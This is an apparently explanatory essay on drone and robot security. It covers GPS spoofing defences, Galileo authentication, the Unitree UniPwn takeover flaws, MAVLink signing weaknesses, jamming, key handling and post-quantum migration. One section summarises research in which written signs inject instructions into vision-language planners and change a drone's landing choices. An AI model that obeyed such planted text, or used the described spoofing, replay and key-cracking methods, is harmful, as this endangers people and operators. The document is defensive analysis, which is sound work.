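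The result carries over well to military drones that rely on civil GPS, as many cheap ones do. It is much weaker evidence about aircraft with encrypted receivers. Shrestha and colleagues state as a fact that an attacker brought down the RQ-170 by spoofing, but the Texas trial cannot support that, because the Hornet Mini had only a civil receiver. The method's range is also uncertain. The team transmitted from 620 metres, and Humphreys calculated that the method should work from several tens of kilometres, since real GPS signals are so weak that drowning them out takes little power. He did not test this, and tracking a moving drone to within a few metres gets harder with distance.

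### Checks inside the receiver and the drone

The cheapest defence is a sensor that measures the total radio power in the GPS band. Humphreys told the House Committee on Homeland Security that such a sensor would readily have detected his attack because of the extra power his team used. A more careful spoofer can keep the counterfeit signals only slightly stronger than the real ones, and the sensor will usually miss them.

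A receiver can also use more than one satellite system, which forces the spoofer to imitate all of them consistently. By Humphreys's estimate, the spoofer's task grows only in proportion to the number of signals, and the defence works only if software compares them. Receivers that use several systems are common in 2026, but a receiver can use them to get a better position without checking one against another.

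Researchers from Cornell University tried a better detection method at White Sands, which uses a moving antenna. Counterfeit signals from a single transmitter all vary together as the antenna moves, while real signals vary differently because they arrive from different parts of the sky. The method detected every attack in the tests without false alarms. This is good evidence that it works against a single spoofer like the Texas team's, but an enemy with several transmitters would weaken the assumption that all the counterfeits come from one source. The Texas team also expected receivers with this feature to cost several times more than ordinary ones.

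Accelerometers and gyroscopes, together known as inertial sensors, need no outside signal, so nobody can spoof them by radio from a distance. However, the position calculated from them drifts. A constant accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared grows, at $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$, into a position error of 1.8 km after ten minutes. Drones therefore use GPS to correct their inertial sensors, which lets a spoofer corrupt the readings that should reveal the attack.

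Humphreys estimated that a spoofer might add a false acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared to a small drone without being detected by a comparison with its inertial sensors, or 0.1 for a larger aircraft with better sensors. At those rates, the small drone would be 100 metres off after 20 seconds and the larger aircraft 20 metres. Better sensors give no protection if the navigation system doesn't check for suspicious accelerations.

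A drone can find its position by matching a camera image of the ground to a stored map. This position doesn't drift, and radio signals can't alter it. But the method needs recognisable ground, so it fails over open water and in thick cloud, and may also fail over fresh snow. A person can do the matching instead. Elfar, Zhu and colleagues (2019) designed procedures in which the operator occasionally works out where the drone is, to catch attacks that shift its position too gradually for the software to detect. This requires a control link, which an enemy who is spoofing GPS will often jam as well.

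Humphreys thought Google's self-driving car was a good model for autonomous machines because it constantly checked GPS against lasers, radar and cameras. A drone crossing the sea at night has much less to check against than a car, which has a road and a detailed map. As of 2026, inertial sensors are standard on drones and camera navigation is on the market. Combining them is probably the most useful defence for most military drones, though it doesn't make them immune.

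Humphreys and his colleagues also proposed that civil drones heavier than 18 pounds (about 8 kg) be required to withstand or detect four standard spoofing attacks in a laboratory. The rule would have exempted the Hornet Mini. As with any scripted test, manufacturers could also design for the four known attacks, and an enemy could then use a different one.

### Authenticated and encrypted signals

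Another approach is to authenticate the satellite signal itself. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, does this with Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). The first plans date from 2013. According to *From Testing to Operations* by EUSPA, the EU agency that manages the service, public testing began in November 2021 and the service became operational on 24 July 2025.

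OSNMA uses a chain of keys in which each key is a scrambled version of the next one:

$$ K_{i-1} = H(K_i), $$

where $H$ is a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. A satellite sends its navigation data with a tag computed from $K_i$, but releases $K_i$ only later. The receiver then checks that $H(K_i)$ gives a key it already trusts and that $K_i$ produces the tag it received. A forger would have needed $K_i$ before its release. The receiver stores no secret, which suits drones particularly well, because an enemy who captures one learns nothing that helps him forge the signal.

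OSNMA would have obstructed the Texas spoofer, which worked by predicting the satellites' data almost perfectly, because nobody can predict the authentication tags. But OSNMA protects only the message's content, and a receiver works out its position mainly from the message's arrival time. An attacker who records the genuine signals and rebroadcasts them a microsecond late adds 300 metres to each measured distance without changing the data. The receiver also needs its own roughly correct clock, or an attacker can use keys that the satellites have already released. EUSPA acknowledges in *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide* that OSNMA does not prevent spoofing or jamming, though it makes spoofing significantly harder.

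Galileo's operators are testing a partial remedy, the Signal Authentication Service, in which the satellites encrypt the ranging code on one of their frequencies. The receiver records a piece of this signal, then uses a key that OSNMA releases later to decrypt a file containing the code it should have received, and compares the two. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) reports that internal testing began on 3 December 2025 and that the whole constellation should be encrypting this signal within 2026. Because the key arrives after the signal, a drone can use a false position before the check detects it. The check also does not rule out a careful rebroadcast of the genuine signal.

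Inside GNSS (2026) reports that in early 2026 the focus moved from building OSNMA to getting receiver makers to adopt it. A drone with an older receiver gains nothing from OSNMA. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) says the service will later cover more of Galileo's data and the navigation data that GPS satellites broadcast. The United States has no equivalent. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for more robust navigation, says a comparable GPS service would need only a small budget but nobody in government has taken it up. In 2012, Humphreys asked Congress for something similar.

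Military GPS goes further by encrypting the signal itself. Toscano told Congress that the Pentagon had required receivers with this protection on all newly acquired drones since October 2006. Humphreys considered these receivers impractical for civilians because they were bulky, expensive and restricted to authorised users. The US military has since been moving to a newer encrypted signal called M-code. Encryption doesn't prevent jamming or rebroadcasting. An army that builds cheap drones by the hundred thousand also may not want to put controlled cryptographic equipment in machines it expects the enemy to collect.

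### UniPwn and the shared key

On 20 September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw, which they named UniPwn, in robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. It affected the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. Unlike the Texas trial, it allowed a full takeover, since an attacker could run any command on the robot's computer.

The flaw was in the feature that lets an owner connect a new robot to WiFi by sending it the network's details over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that the robots encrypted this exchange with the same keys on every unit, and Makris had already published those keys in July. After decrypting a message, the robot checked only for a fixed word before treating the sender as its owner. It then inserted the network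 details into a system command without checking them for embedded commands, which would run with unrestricted rights.

Each of these mistakes is common, but the shared key made the combination so damaging. If extracting a key from one robot takes an attacker effort $c$, extracting separate keys from $N$ robots takes about $Nc$. With a shared key, the total is only $c$, and he can do the work at home on a robot he has bought. Separate keys would not have fixed the unsafe command, but he would have needed a new key for each robot. The US government's NIST vulnerability database classifies the flaw as the use of a hard-coded cryptographic key.

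An infected robot could also look for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and infect them. The researchers said this would create "a robot botnet that spreads without user intervention". TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* objects that real spread would depend on how owners configure, update and use their robots. It would also depend on how many robots are close together, because Bluetooth Low Energy usually carries only a few tens of metres. An infection grows only if each infected robot reaches more than one vulnerable robot on average. It could therefore take over every robot in a depot of thirty, but would not spread from a police force's only robot dog. According to Red Hot Cyber (2025), Makris warned that an attacker could also block further updates. The owner could then not repair the robot in the usual way.

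Unitree handled the disclosure badly at first. The researchers began contacting the company in May 2025, and they say it stopped replying in July. Particle.news' *Researchers Expose UniPwn Flaws Letting Hackers Seize Unitree Robots and Spread Infections* reports that, after the publication, Unitree said most of the fixes were complete and updates would follow soon. Makris had earlier found a backdoor in an older model, the Go1, which raised the question of whether such flaws were careless or deliberate. Hard-coded keys are a common mistake in consumer electronics, so they are poor evidence of intent.

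In early 2026 Makris disclosed another hard-coded key, in Unitree's update files. *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), the notice published by the group AHA!, says that because the company had been hostile to such reports in the past, nobody had tried to warn it. The key is of limited use by itself, but an attacker who could also interfere with the delivery of updates could install anything on robots in the field. Properly signed updates are meant to remove this risk.

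A third case went better. In May 2026 a researcher named Laflamme reported that Unitree's cloud service gave out any G1's encryption key without checking that the person asking owned the robot. One breach could therefore reach many robots even if each had its own key. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026) reports that the company fixed the server within about two months and paid $5,000 in rewards, and that Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal. The flaws in the robot itself are harder to fix. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that, as of 27 August, owners still had no confirmed firmware version that removed them.

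These results apply directly to some armed forces, because according to AHA!, police and military users in the United States and Europe own Unitree robots. Purpose-built military machines run different software, and UniPwn does not show whether any particular one is vulnerable. But armies also have a reason to share keys, because soldiers want to fly any drone with any controller, and the easiest way to arrange that is to give the whole batch one key. An enemy who recovers one drone with its key intact then has the key to all of them.

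### Signs that change a robot's decisions

Some newer robots decide what to do next using a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in pictures and text together and answers in text. Because the model can read, it may treat a sign saying that a crowded roof is a safe place to land as information or even as an instruction. Researchers call this prompt injection. A sign with a false statement is misdirection, but a sign with an order that the robot carries out is closer to takeover, even though the attacker never touches the radio link or the software.

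*CHAI* (2025) describes the most relevant tests for drones. The researchers designed signs to change the decisions of AI agents in many different scenes, first searching for effective wording and then adjusting the signs' appearance. They tested the signs on three agents. One chose emergency landing sites for a drone, another made driving decisions, and the third tracked objects. The signs changed the agents' decisions in up to 93% of cases. This is the best result, not an average, so it shows that the attack can be very reliable in favourable conditions but not how often it would work in general.

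*Extended to Reality* (2026) gives a better idea of what happens with real objects. The researchers photographed a scene and had an AI model, GPT-4o-mini, propose a text and where to put it. A person wrote the text on an object, such as a whiteboard, and placed the object there. The researchers then took a new photograph and tested whether it misled a second model. They made 216 such images. The attacks succeeded least often outdoors, averaging between 43.3% and 50.3%, probably because the light was uneven and the scenes were more complicated.

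Even if all 216 images had been taken outdoors, the margin of error from chance alone would be about 7 percentage points either way, and it is wider because some were taken elsewhere. More importantly, no robot moved in the experiment, which shows only that a physical sign can change a model's answer about a photograph. What a robot would do depends on how it uses the answers. If it acts on the first wrong answer, and each image misleads the model independently with a probability of 47%, then three images give the attacker an 85% chance. If it acts only when three answers in a row agree, the attacker's chance falls to about 10%. Successive images from a moving robot are not independent, so the true figures would be closer together, but the robot's designer clearly has a lot of influence over them.

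*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tests a later step, after the robot has read the sign. The experimenters used no camera and added hostile text directly to the list of observations that the robots' language models received. They describe their success rates as an upper bound because real text recognition makes mistakes. They also tested a second route, in which the attacker alters the task before it reaches the robot, for example through a compromised task queue. This is much the same as breaking into a ground station, and protecting the cameras would not prevent it. Other researchers study physical prompt injection against robot arms in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026).

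These results carry over to military systems less directly than the others. A drone whose software only follows a shape or matches a picture of a tank cannot read, so a written sign has no special effect on it, although other visual tricks might. The researchers could also query their models as often as they liked while designing an attack. An enemy would usually have to practise on a public model and hope that the military one behaves similarly, which it may well do if it was adapted from a public model. However, the attack costs almost nothing to try, and a sign on a roof looks harmless.

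One defence is to make the robot ignore text or obey only authenticated instructions. *CHAI* accepts that this can work in tightly constrained settings, and a surveillance drone on a fixed route may be constrained enough. The paper argues that it fails elsewhere, because a driverless car has to read signs held up by road workers, who have no cryptographic keys. For machines that have to read, *CHAI* proposes that the robot judge whether an instruction is appropriate given its physical state, surroundings and mission. That is sensible, but if the same model makes this judgement, a better sign may influence that judgement too. Fixed limits in separate software, such as a list of approved landing sites, are cruder but harder to manipulate with text.

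## What cryptography can guarantee on a control link

Good cryptography makes it practically impossible for a stranger to give a drone orders, as long as the keys stay secret and the drone checks every message. But it cannot ensure that an order arrives or distinguish a key's owner from someone who stole it. Jamming and capture are therefore much harder to defend against than forged commands.

### One command from operator to drone

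When the operator of the railway drone orders it to return home, a modern link protects the command with authenticated encryption, which scrambles the message and computes its tag in one operation. The ground station supplies the secret key, the command, a number it has never used with that key, and a readable header such as the drone's identity. The tag covers all of these. The drone first recomputes the tag. It discards the message if the result differs or if the number is no higher than the last one it accepted.

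The number works as a counter against replay, but the encryption depends on it too. If the ground station uses one number twice, it combines two commands $m_1$ and $m_2$ with the same secret stream, and an eavesdropper can compute

$$ c_1 \oplus c_2 = m_1 \oplus m_2. $$

AES-GCM, one of the most common encryption methods, requires a nonce, a number that must never be used twice with the same key. If two commands are encrypted with the same key and nonce, an attacker who guesses one can read the other, and may also be able to forge the tags that authenticate commands. A ground station makes this mistake if it restarts its nonce count after every reboot but keeps the old key.

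A counter does not stop an attacker from delaying a command. The attacker can jam the drone's receiver while recording the command. Because the drone has not received that command's number, it will accept the recording later if no newer command has got through. An order to descend, sent while the drone was over a field, might then arrive when it is over a motorway. To prevent this, each command can carry an expiry time after which the drone ignores it.

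Both ends also need the same key, which is simplest to load by cable before the flight. They can also agree on a key by radio using a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which starts from two public numbers, a prime $p$ and a number $g$. The ground station picks a secret $a$ and sends $g^a \bmod p$, while the drone picks a secret $b$ and sends $g^b \bmod p$. Both can then compute the key, $g^{ab} \bmod p$. If $p$ is large enough, nobody knows how an ordinary computer could work out the key from the two transmitted values in a reasonable time.

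An attacker in the middle could run a separate key exchange with each side, so each side has to authenticate the value it sends with a key that the other already trusts. If both sides delete their secrets and the shared key after each flight, an enemy who captures the drone next week cannot decrypt recordings of this week's flights.

A stolen key is useful for less time if keys are replaced often. Revoking a key, or withdrawing it before it expires, takes effect only when the machines that trust it learn of the revocation, and a jammed drone won't receive that message. Keys that expire after a day or a single mission partly solve this problem, but the drone then needs a trustworthy clock, and many drones take the time from GPS, which attackers can spoof.

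Cryptographers have proved a bound on forgery for many of these schemes. If an attacker makes $q$ attempts against a tag of $t$ bits, his chance of success is at most about

$$ \frac{q}{2^t} + \varepsilon, $$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how well he can distinguish the underlying keyed function from a random one. The proof shows that anyone who forged messages more often than this could use the same method to break the underlying function. Nobody has proved that $\varepsilon$ is small for the functions in general use, and confidence in them comes from decades of failed attacks. The proof also assumes random and secret keys, numbers that never repeat where the scheme requires it, and software that does what the mathematics describes.

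### The MAVLink signature

MAVLink is an open protocol that carries commands to drones and status reports back. The two dominant open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, use it, according to *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026). Version 1 had no authentication, so anyone who could transmit on the right frequency could send commands. Version 2 offers optional signing, which authenticates messages but doesn't encrypt them, so an eavesdropper can still read everything, including the drone's position.

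MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* specifies 13 extra bytes for each signed message. One byte identifies the link, six hold a timestamp and the last six hold a 48-bit tag. The sender computes the tag with SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a random-looking number of 256 bits, and keeps only the beginning:

$$ \text{tag} = \text{first 48 bits of } \mathrm{SHA256}(\text{key} \,\|\, \text{message} \,\|\, \text{link ID} \,\|\, \text{timestamp}), $$

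where $\|$ means "followed by". The key is 32 bytes long, and both ends store it.

A forger without the key can only guess the tag. If he sends 1,000 forgeries a second for an hour, the chance that the drone accepts at least one is about

$$ \frac{1{,}000 \times 3{,}600}{2^{48}} \approx \frac{3.6 \times 10^{6}}{2.8 \times 10^{14}} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-8}, $$

or 1.3 in 100 million. At that rate he would wait nearly 9,000 years on average for one success. He would also struggle to keep up the pace, because common telemetry radios carry at most 250 kilobits a second and a signed command takes up roughly 55 bytes. That allows fewer than 600 attempts a second. A tag of 48 bits is short by modern standards, but it is long enough for this purpose.

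*Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* calls the MAVLink tag HMAC-SHA256, a well-studied construction that runs the hash function twice. The MAVLink specification gives a simpler formula with a known weakness. Anyone who sees its complete output can extend the message and compute a valid hash for the longer version without the key. MAVLink prevents this attack by transmitting only 48 of the 256 bits, so an attacker would have to guess the other 208.

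A key is much easier to guess if a person chose it. MAVLink lets the operator create the key by running a typed phrase through SHA-256. An attacker who records one signed message can then test phrases on his own computer, without sending anything to the drone. At a billion guesses a second, which is realistic for a good graphics card, he could test every password of eight lowercase letters in about three and a half minutes. A second recorded message would confirm the match. The key should therefore come from a random number generator.

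The timestamp counts 10-microsecond steps since the start of 2015 and must increase with every message. The receiver rejects a message that is older than the last one on the same link, or more than a minute behind its own clock. This stops ordinary replay, but an attacker who blocks everything newer can still deliver a command up to a minute late.

### Where the signature does not apply

Message signing protects a drone only if it is turned on, and PX4 leaves it off by default. In March 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned in *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026) that anyone with access to the MAVLink interface of an unsigned PX4 drone could run commands on its computer. The Spanish record of the same flaw, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), rates it critical, at 9.3 out of 10. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* describes the open default as intentional, for development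 and testing, and leaves securing the link to manufacturers. If a manufacturer does nothing, any stranger in range can crash the drone with a standard command.

A PX4 drone that has no key accepts one from anyone who can reach it, because it has nothing to check the sender against. An attacker who connects before the owner does can install his own key and lock out the owner, who then has to remove the key file from the drone's memory card. PX4 therefore advises owners to install the first key over a trusted connection before exposing the drone to an untrusted one.

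Replay protection is weakest just after a drone starts. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, the drone saves its latest timestamp only if it shuts down properly, and most users pull out the battery instead. The stored timestamp then usually dates from the day the owner installed the key. A drone that has just restarted and has not yet obtained the current time may therefore accept a command that an attacker recorded on any flight since that day. A fresh signed message from the real ground station would end this vulnerability.

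PX4 also accepts a few kinds of message without a signature, including the "heartbeat" that devices send to show that they are present. If a drone relies on heartbeats to decide whether it still has an operator, an attacker could delay its return home by jamming the real ground station and sending false heartbeats. PX4's documentation warns that attackers can forge these messages, but it does not describe this particular attack.

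An intruder in the ground station can sign any message he likes. *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025) describes a stealthy attack in which he sends messages that look innocuous individually but together lead to unsafe behaviour. The paper proposes checking during the flight that the whole sequence of messages follows a specified protocol. For example, such a check could block a new route while the drone is landing. This limits what the intruder can do, but it won't catch a harmful command that follows the protocol.

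PX4 recommends authenticated encryption on the radio or network underneath MAVLink as an alternative to signing. This also hides the content and relies on standard, reviewed cryptography. Experts reviewed the draft MAVLink signing protocol, but nobody has audited PX4's implementation of it. An owner who can choose should probably use both, since signing also protects any part of the route that the encryption does not cover. Not every encrypted radio is adequate, however. The common SiK telemetry radios can encrypt, but they use one fixed key for every radio in the network.

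### Keeping the signal above the noise

A jammer can block commands without breaking the cryptography by adding enough noise that the receiver misreads some bits. A single wrong bit makes the drone reject the message. If noise flips each bit with a probability of 1%, a signed command of 440 bits arrives intact with a probability of $0.99^{440}$, or about 1.2%. Error-correcting codes add spare bits that let the receiver correct some errors, but any code fails if there is enough noise.

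One countermeasure is frequency hopping, in which both radios switch channels many times a second in an order they compute from a shared key. If there are 50 channels, a jammer who does not know the order can spread his power over all of them, but only a fiftieth of it then reaches the channel in use. He can instead concentrate on ten channels and spoil a fifth of the hops, which a good error-correcting code can repair. A more capable jammer listens for the current channel and jams it before the next hop. A radio that hops 100 times a second stays on each channel for 10 milliseconds, which gives modern equipment plenty of time to find and jam it.

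In direct-sequence spread spectrum, the transmitter multiplies each bit of data by a much faster sequence of plus and minus ones, which spreads the signal over a wide band. The receiver multiplies by the same sequence and recovers the bit. The same step spreads out the jammer's signal, so most of its power falls outside the narrow band that the receiver keeps. Engineers call the advantage the processing gain:

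$$ G = 10 \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\text{spread bandwidth}}{\text{data rate}}\right). $$

A link that spreads 10 kilobits a second over 20 MHz has a processing gain of $10 \log_{10} 2{,}000$, or about 33 decibels. The receiver in effect weakens the jamming signal by a factor of 2,000. Cryptography helps because a secret key can generate the spreading sequence, and a jammer who knew that sequence could transmit it himself and lose much less of his power.

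This sounds like a huge margin, but distance can use most of it up. Received power falls with the square of the distance, so with similar antennas and a clear line of sight, the ratio of jamming to signal at the drone is

$$ \frac{J}{S} = \frac{P_J}{P_S}\left(\frac{d_S}{d_J}\right)^2, $$

where $P_J$ and $P_S$ are the transmitting powers of the jammer and the operator, and $d_J$ and $d_S$ are their distances from the drone. Say the receiver needs the signal to be ten times stronger than the jamming after the processing gain. It can then tolerate $J/S$ up to 200. If the operator is 10 km away and the jammer 1 km away, the distances alone give the jammer a factor of 100. He needs only twice the operator's power. A drone that attacks defended targets usually flies away from its operator and towards the jammers, so this is a typical situation.

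The gain also depends on a low data rate. Video at 5 megabits a second over the same 20 MHz has a gain of only 6 decibels, a factor of four. A pilot who steers by video therefore loses the picture long before the drone stops receiving commands. A drone that needs only an occasional "continue" or "return" is much harder to cut off, which is a good reason to let it fly itself between commands.

### Directional antennas, spare links and fibre

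A directional antenna sends most of its power towards the other end of the link and picks up less from other directions. Its beam width in degrees is roughly $70\lambda/D$, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $D$ the antenna's diameter. A 30 cm dish at 5 GHz, where the wavelength is 6 cm, has a beam about 14 degrees wide. A ground antenna like this sends a stronger signal to the drone and is harder for the enemy to detect from the side.

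However, the drone has to carry a directional antenna itself to protect its reception of commands. A small drone has little room for one and has to keep it pointed at the operator through every turn. An array of small antennas can steer its beam electronically and reduce its sensitivity towards a jammer, but it adds weight, uses more power and costs more. Neither works well if the jammer is in nearly the same direction as the operator.

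Spare links help in a different way. If three links each fail 10% of the time and fail independently, all three are down only 0.1% of the time. But links under attack do not fail independently. One jammer can cover several nearby bands, and two mobile phone networks may share a mast or its power supply. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi et al., 2026) lists among the defences for air taxis a 5G connection paired with a separate aviation band, spread spectrum, steered beams and authenticated encryption. Links that different owners run in widely separated bands should share fewer causes of failure.

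*New research designed to protect drones from cyber threats* (Sensors and Systems, 2026) reports that researchers at Adelaide University have built a system that lets a drone use mobile networks, WiFi and other radio links at once and switch when one fails. They ran it on a drone's onboard hardware and plan further trials, but the article gives no results against a jammer. Each extra link gives an attacker another way in, so the drone has to authenticate commands on all of them. It also has to compare timestamps across links, or an attacker could record a command on one and replay it on another.

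Fibre-optic control links avoid radio jamming because their signals travel as light inside a glass fibre. The drone unwinds the fibre from an onboard spool as it flies. Broadband Breakfast's *Fiber-Connected Military Drones Are Rewriting Modern Warfare* (2026) reports that most models carry 6 to 18 miles of fibre (about 10 to 29 km), and puts the cost at a couple of hundred dollars. The drones first appeared in Ukraine, and Hezbollah has since used them against Israeli soldiers in southern Lebanon. The fibre carries clear video as well as commands, and the enemy has no radio signal to detect or intercept.

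Fibre mostly limits a drone's range and mobility. Ten kilometres of fibre a quarter of a millimetre thick weigh about 0.7 kg without the spool, which reduces the payload a small drone can carry. The fibre can catch on trees, and a passing vehicle can cut it. The drone can't easily circle a building or return along its route without tangling the line, so fibre suits one-way attacks much better than filming a railway for an hour. The enemy can also follow the fibre on the ground back towards the operator. Fibre protects the control link but not GPS, although a pilot with clear video can usually manage without GPS.

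### Keys in a captured drone

On a PX4 drone with signing turned on, the secret key is stored in a file on the memory card. The file's permissions allow only its owner to read it, but they don't protect the key once an enemy puts the card into his own computer. Every device that communicates with the drone uses the same key, including the ground station and any camera that uses MAVLink, so he can then sign messages as any of them. If the rest of the fleet has the same key, the enemy can command those drones too, much as UniPwn's shared key exposed every Unitree robot of the affected models.

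Strand and Wiik (2022), in *Security for Autonomous and Unmanned Devices*, surveyed research on protecting small autonomous machines from skilled and motivated enemies. They found many of the works lacking in rigour and maturity, and concluded that tamper protection is crucial for stored data and communication keys. This seems right, since authenticated encryption is useless against someone who can read the key off a card. The survey is four years old, but PX4's current documentation suggests that ordinary practice has not changed much. *Cybersecurity and cryptographic methods in unmanned systems*, a separate study from the Norwegian defence research institute FFI, partly aims to bring drone engineers and cryptographers together, because each group overlooks problems that the other would recognise.

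A better design keeps the key inside a secure chip, which computes tags on request but never releases the key. The enemy then has to attack the chip. He can measure its power use while it calculates, since small variations may reveal the key (a side-channel attack), or disturb its voltage at the right moment to make it skip a check (fault injection). Good chips resist both attacks, but an enemy with a laboratory and a supply of captured drones can try many times. He may not need to extract the key. If the chip computes a tag for any message the flight controller gives it, he can connect his own computer to the chip and use it to tag his own messages until the owner revokes the key.

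Separate keys limit what he gains. The owner can keep one master key $K$ in a protected place and compute a key for each drone from its serial number $i$:

$$ k_i = F(K, i). $$

If $F$ is a good keyed function, an attacker who extracts drone $i$'s key $k_i$ learns nothing useful about the master key $K$ or any other drone's key. When drone 17 goes missing, the ground station stops accepting $k_{17}$, and the other drones operate as before. But holding $K$ makes the ground station a more valuable target, so $K$ should not be stored on a laptop that is taken to the front.

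Drones that talk to one another often need a group key as well, and when one drone is lost, the owner must replace the key in all the others. With 1,024 drones, sending the new key to each survivor separately takes 1,023 messages. A tree of keys reduces this to about 20 broadcasts. The owner divides the fleet into halves, quarters and so on, gives each group its own key, and after a capture replaces only the ten group keys that the lost drone knew. A jammed drone may miss the broadcasts and drop out of the group.

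PX4 has no automatic key replacement, and it rejects any change of key while the motors are armed. This rule stops an attacker who has stolen the key from locking out the owner in mid-air, but the owner also can't revoke a stolen key until the drone has landed.

The last defence for a captured drone's key is to erase it. A drone can keep the key in memory that loses its contents without power, and erase it when someone opens the case or when the drone detects a crash. Memory that empties by itself is safer because it doesn't need a working computer, but a brief power fault in flight also erases the key. Erasing the key after a long loss of contact has a similar problem, because an enemy can jam the link and leave a healthy drone unable to accept any command. This may be acceptable for an armed drone, provided it ends its mission safely without new orders. The owner should still revoke the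 key as soon as a drone disappears, rather than rely on erasure.

### Orders that need several approvals

An owner can reduce the danger from one stolen key by making the drone demand approval from several people. For example, it might release a weapon only if two of three officers sign the same order, each with a separate key. If an enemy has a 5% chance of compromising each officer's station, and the three are independent, his chance of getting at least two is

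$$ 3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 \approx 0.7\%. $$

Requiring all three signatures would cut this to about 0.01%, but would make the order harder to give. If each officer can reach the drone 90% of the time, at least two can do so 97% of the time, and all three only 73% of the time. A "return home" order should probably need just one signature, because failing to deliver it is usually worse than receiving a false one. These figures are too optimistic if the officers use the same software, since one flaw could then compromise every station. Requiring several approvals also does not help if all the officers are relying on the same false information.

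Machines that coordinate among themselves have a related problem, because a captured member of the group can tell each of the others something different. Computer scientists call such a member Byzantine, or simply a traitor. In 1980 Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that, without signatures, $n$ machines can be sure of agreeing despite $f$ traitors only if

$$ n \ge 3f + 1. $$

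Ten drones can therefore tolerate three traitors, while nine can tolerate only two.

If one drone in a group of three is a traitor, the other two may be unable to tell which. When the leader, A, is the traitor, it can order B to attack and C to return. B then honestly tells C that A ordered it to attack. C would receive the same two conflicting messages if A were honest and B were lying, so no rule works for C in both cases. With a fourth drone, the three followers can compare the orders they received and follow the majority.

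If each drone signs its messages with a private key that nobody else holds, drone B can pass on drone A's signed order but cannot forge one. If A signs two different orders, the pair proves that A is a traitor, and the others can fall back on a fixed plan. A leader's order can therefore reach all the honest drones consistently, however many traitors there are.

This result assumes that messages between honest drones arrive within a known time. Jamming can prevent this, and the group then again needs at least $3f + 1$ drones to tolerate $f$ traitors, even with signatures. Since all $f$ traitors may stay silent, a group of ten drones with up to three traitors cannot wait for more than seven answers. Any two sets of seven share at least four drones, so at least one honest drone belongs to both and will not support two conflicting decisions. A group of nine could wait for only six answers, and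 two sets of six might share only the three traitors, who could support conflicting decisions.

MAVLink's "signatures" do not prove which device sent a message, because every device with the shared key can produce every other device's tag. One captured drone could pose as all ten in its group. Even the Byzantine agreement theorem for messages without signatures assumes that each machine knows who sent a message, so a group with a single shared key cannot count on tolerating any traitors. Separate keys fix that, but the theorem then covers at most three traitors among ten drones, however they were compromised. If all ten run the same flawed software, an attacker who can compromise three can probably compromise more.

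### Replacing keys that a quantum computer could break

A large quantum computer could break Diffie–Hellman exchange and the public-key signatures in general use. Nobody has built one, but an enemy can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. The White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (22 June 2026) gives this risk as a reason to act. For a drone, the danger is greatest for video and routes that must stay secret for many years, since an old command such as "return home" would be of little use to an enemy by then.

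Quantum computers threaten shared-key cryptography much less than public-key cryptography. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that NIST, the US standards agency, believes its approved shared-key methods with at least 128 bits of security will withstand quantum computers. MAVLink signs messages with a 32-byte shared key, so an owner who loads random keys by cable has little to change on the control link. The owner does need to replace the signature that approves software updates.

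On 27 October 2026, NIST finalised its plan to retire public-key methods that are vulnerable to quantum computers. It will discourage them after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. While they are discouraged, an organisation may still use them if it assesses and accepts the risk, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026). A government memorandum requires the most sensitive US federal systems to use post-quantum methods to establish keys by the end of 2030 and to sign by the end of 2031. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, so most military drones follow a different timetable.

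ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* reports that new commercial equipment for these systems must support quantum-resistant methods from 2027, and that older equipment that can't support them faces removal by 2030. The Pentagon's strategy sets deadlines of 2030 for high-impact systems and 2031 for the wider force. According to *Post-Quantum Has a Deadline* by Live Trading News, a minor outlet that quotes the official documents, the EU wants to finish the switch for high-risk uses by the end of 2030, and Britain wants to finish it for its highest-priority systems by 2031. Both aim to complete most of the rest by 2035.

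These dates look ambitious. NIST says that earlier changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years, and it published the first new standards only in August 2024. The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* reports that congressional auditors found in October that federal agencies had not prepared adequately and, for example, had not fully identified their vulnerable systems. NIST also allows an old and a new method to protect the same link together, so that an attacker has to break both. This is a sensible precaution, because cryptographers have had much less time to attack the new methods.

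The size of the new signatures is a particular problem for drones. Regenscheid (2026), in slides for NIST, gives 2,420 bytes for ML-DSA-44, a smaller version of the main new signature standard, and warns of significant challenges on links with little bandwidth. On the 10-kilobit link with 33 decibels of processing gain, one such signature would take 1.9 seconds to send, compared with about 5 milliseconds for MAVLink's six-byte tag. Raising the data rate would shorten the wait but reduce resistance to jamming.

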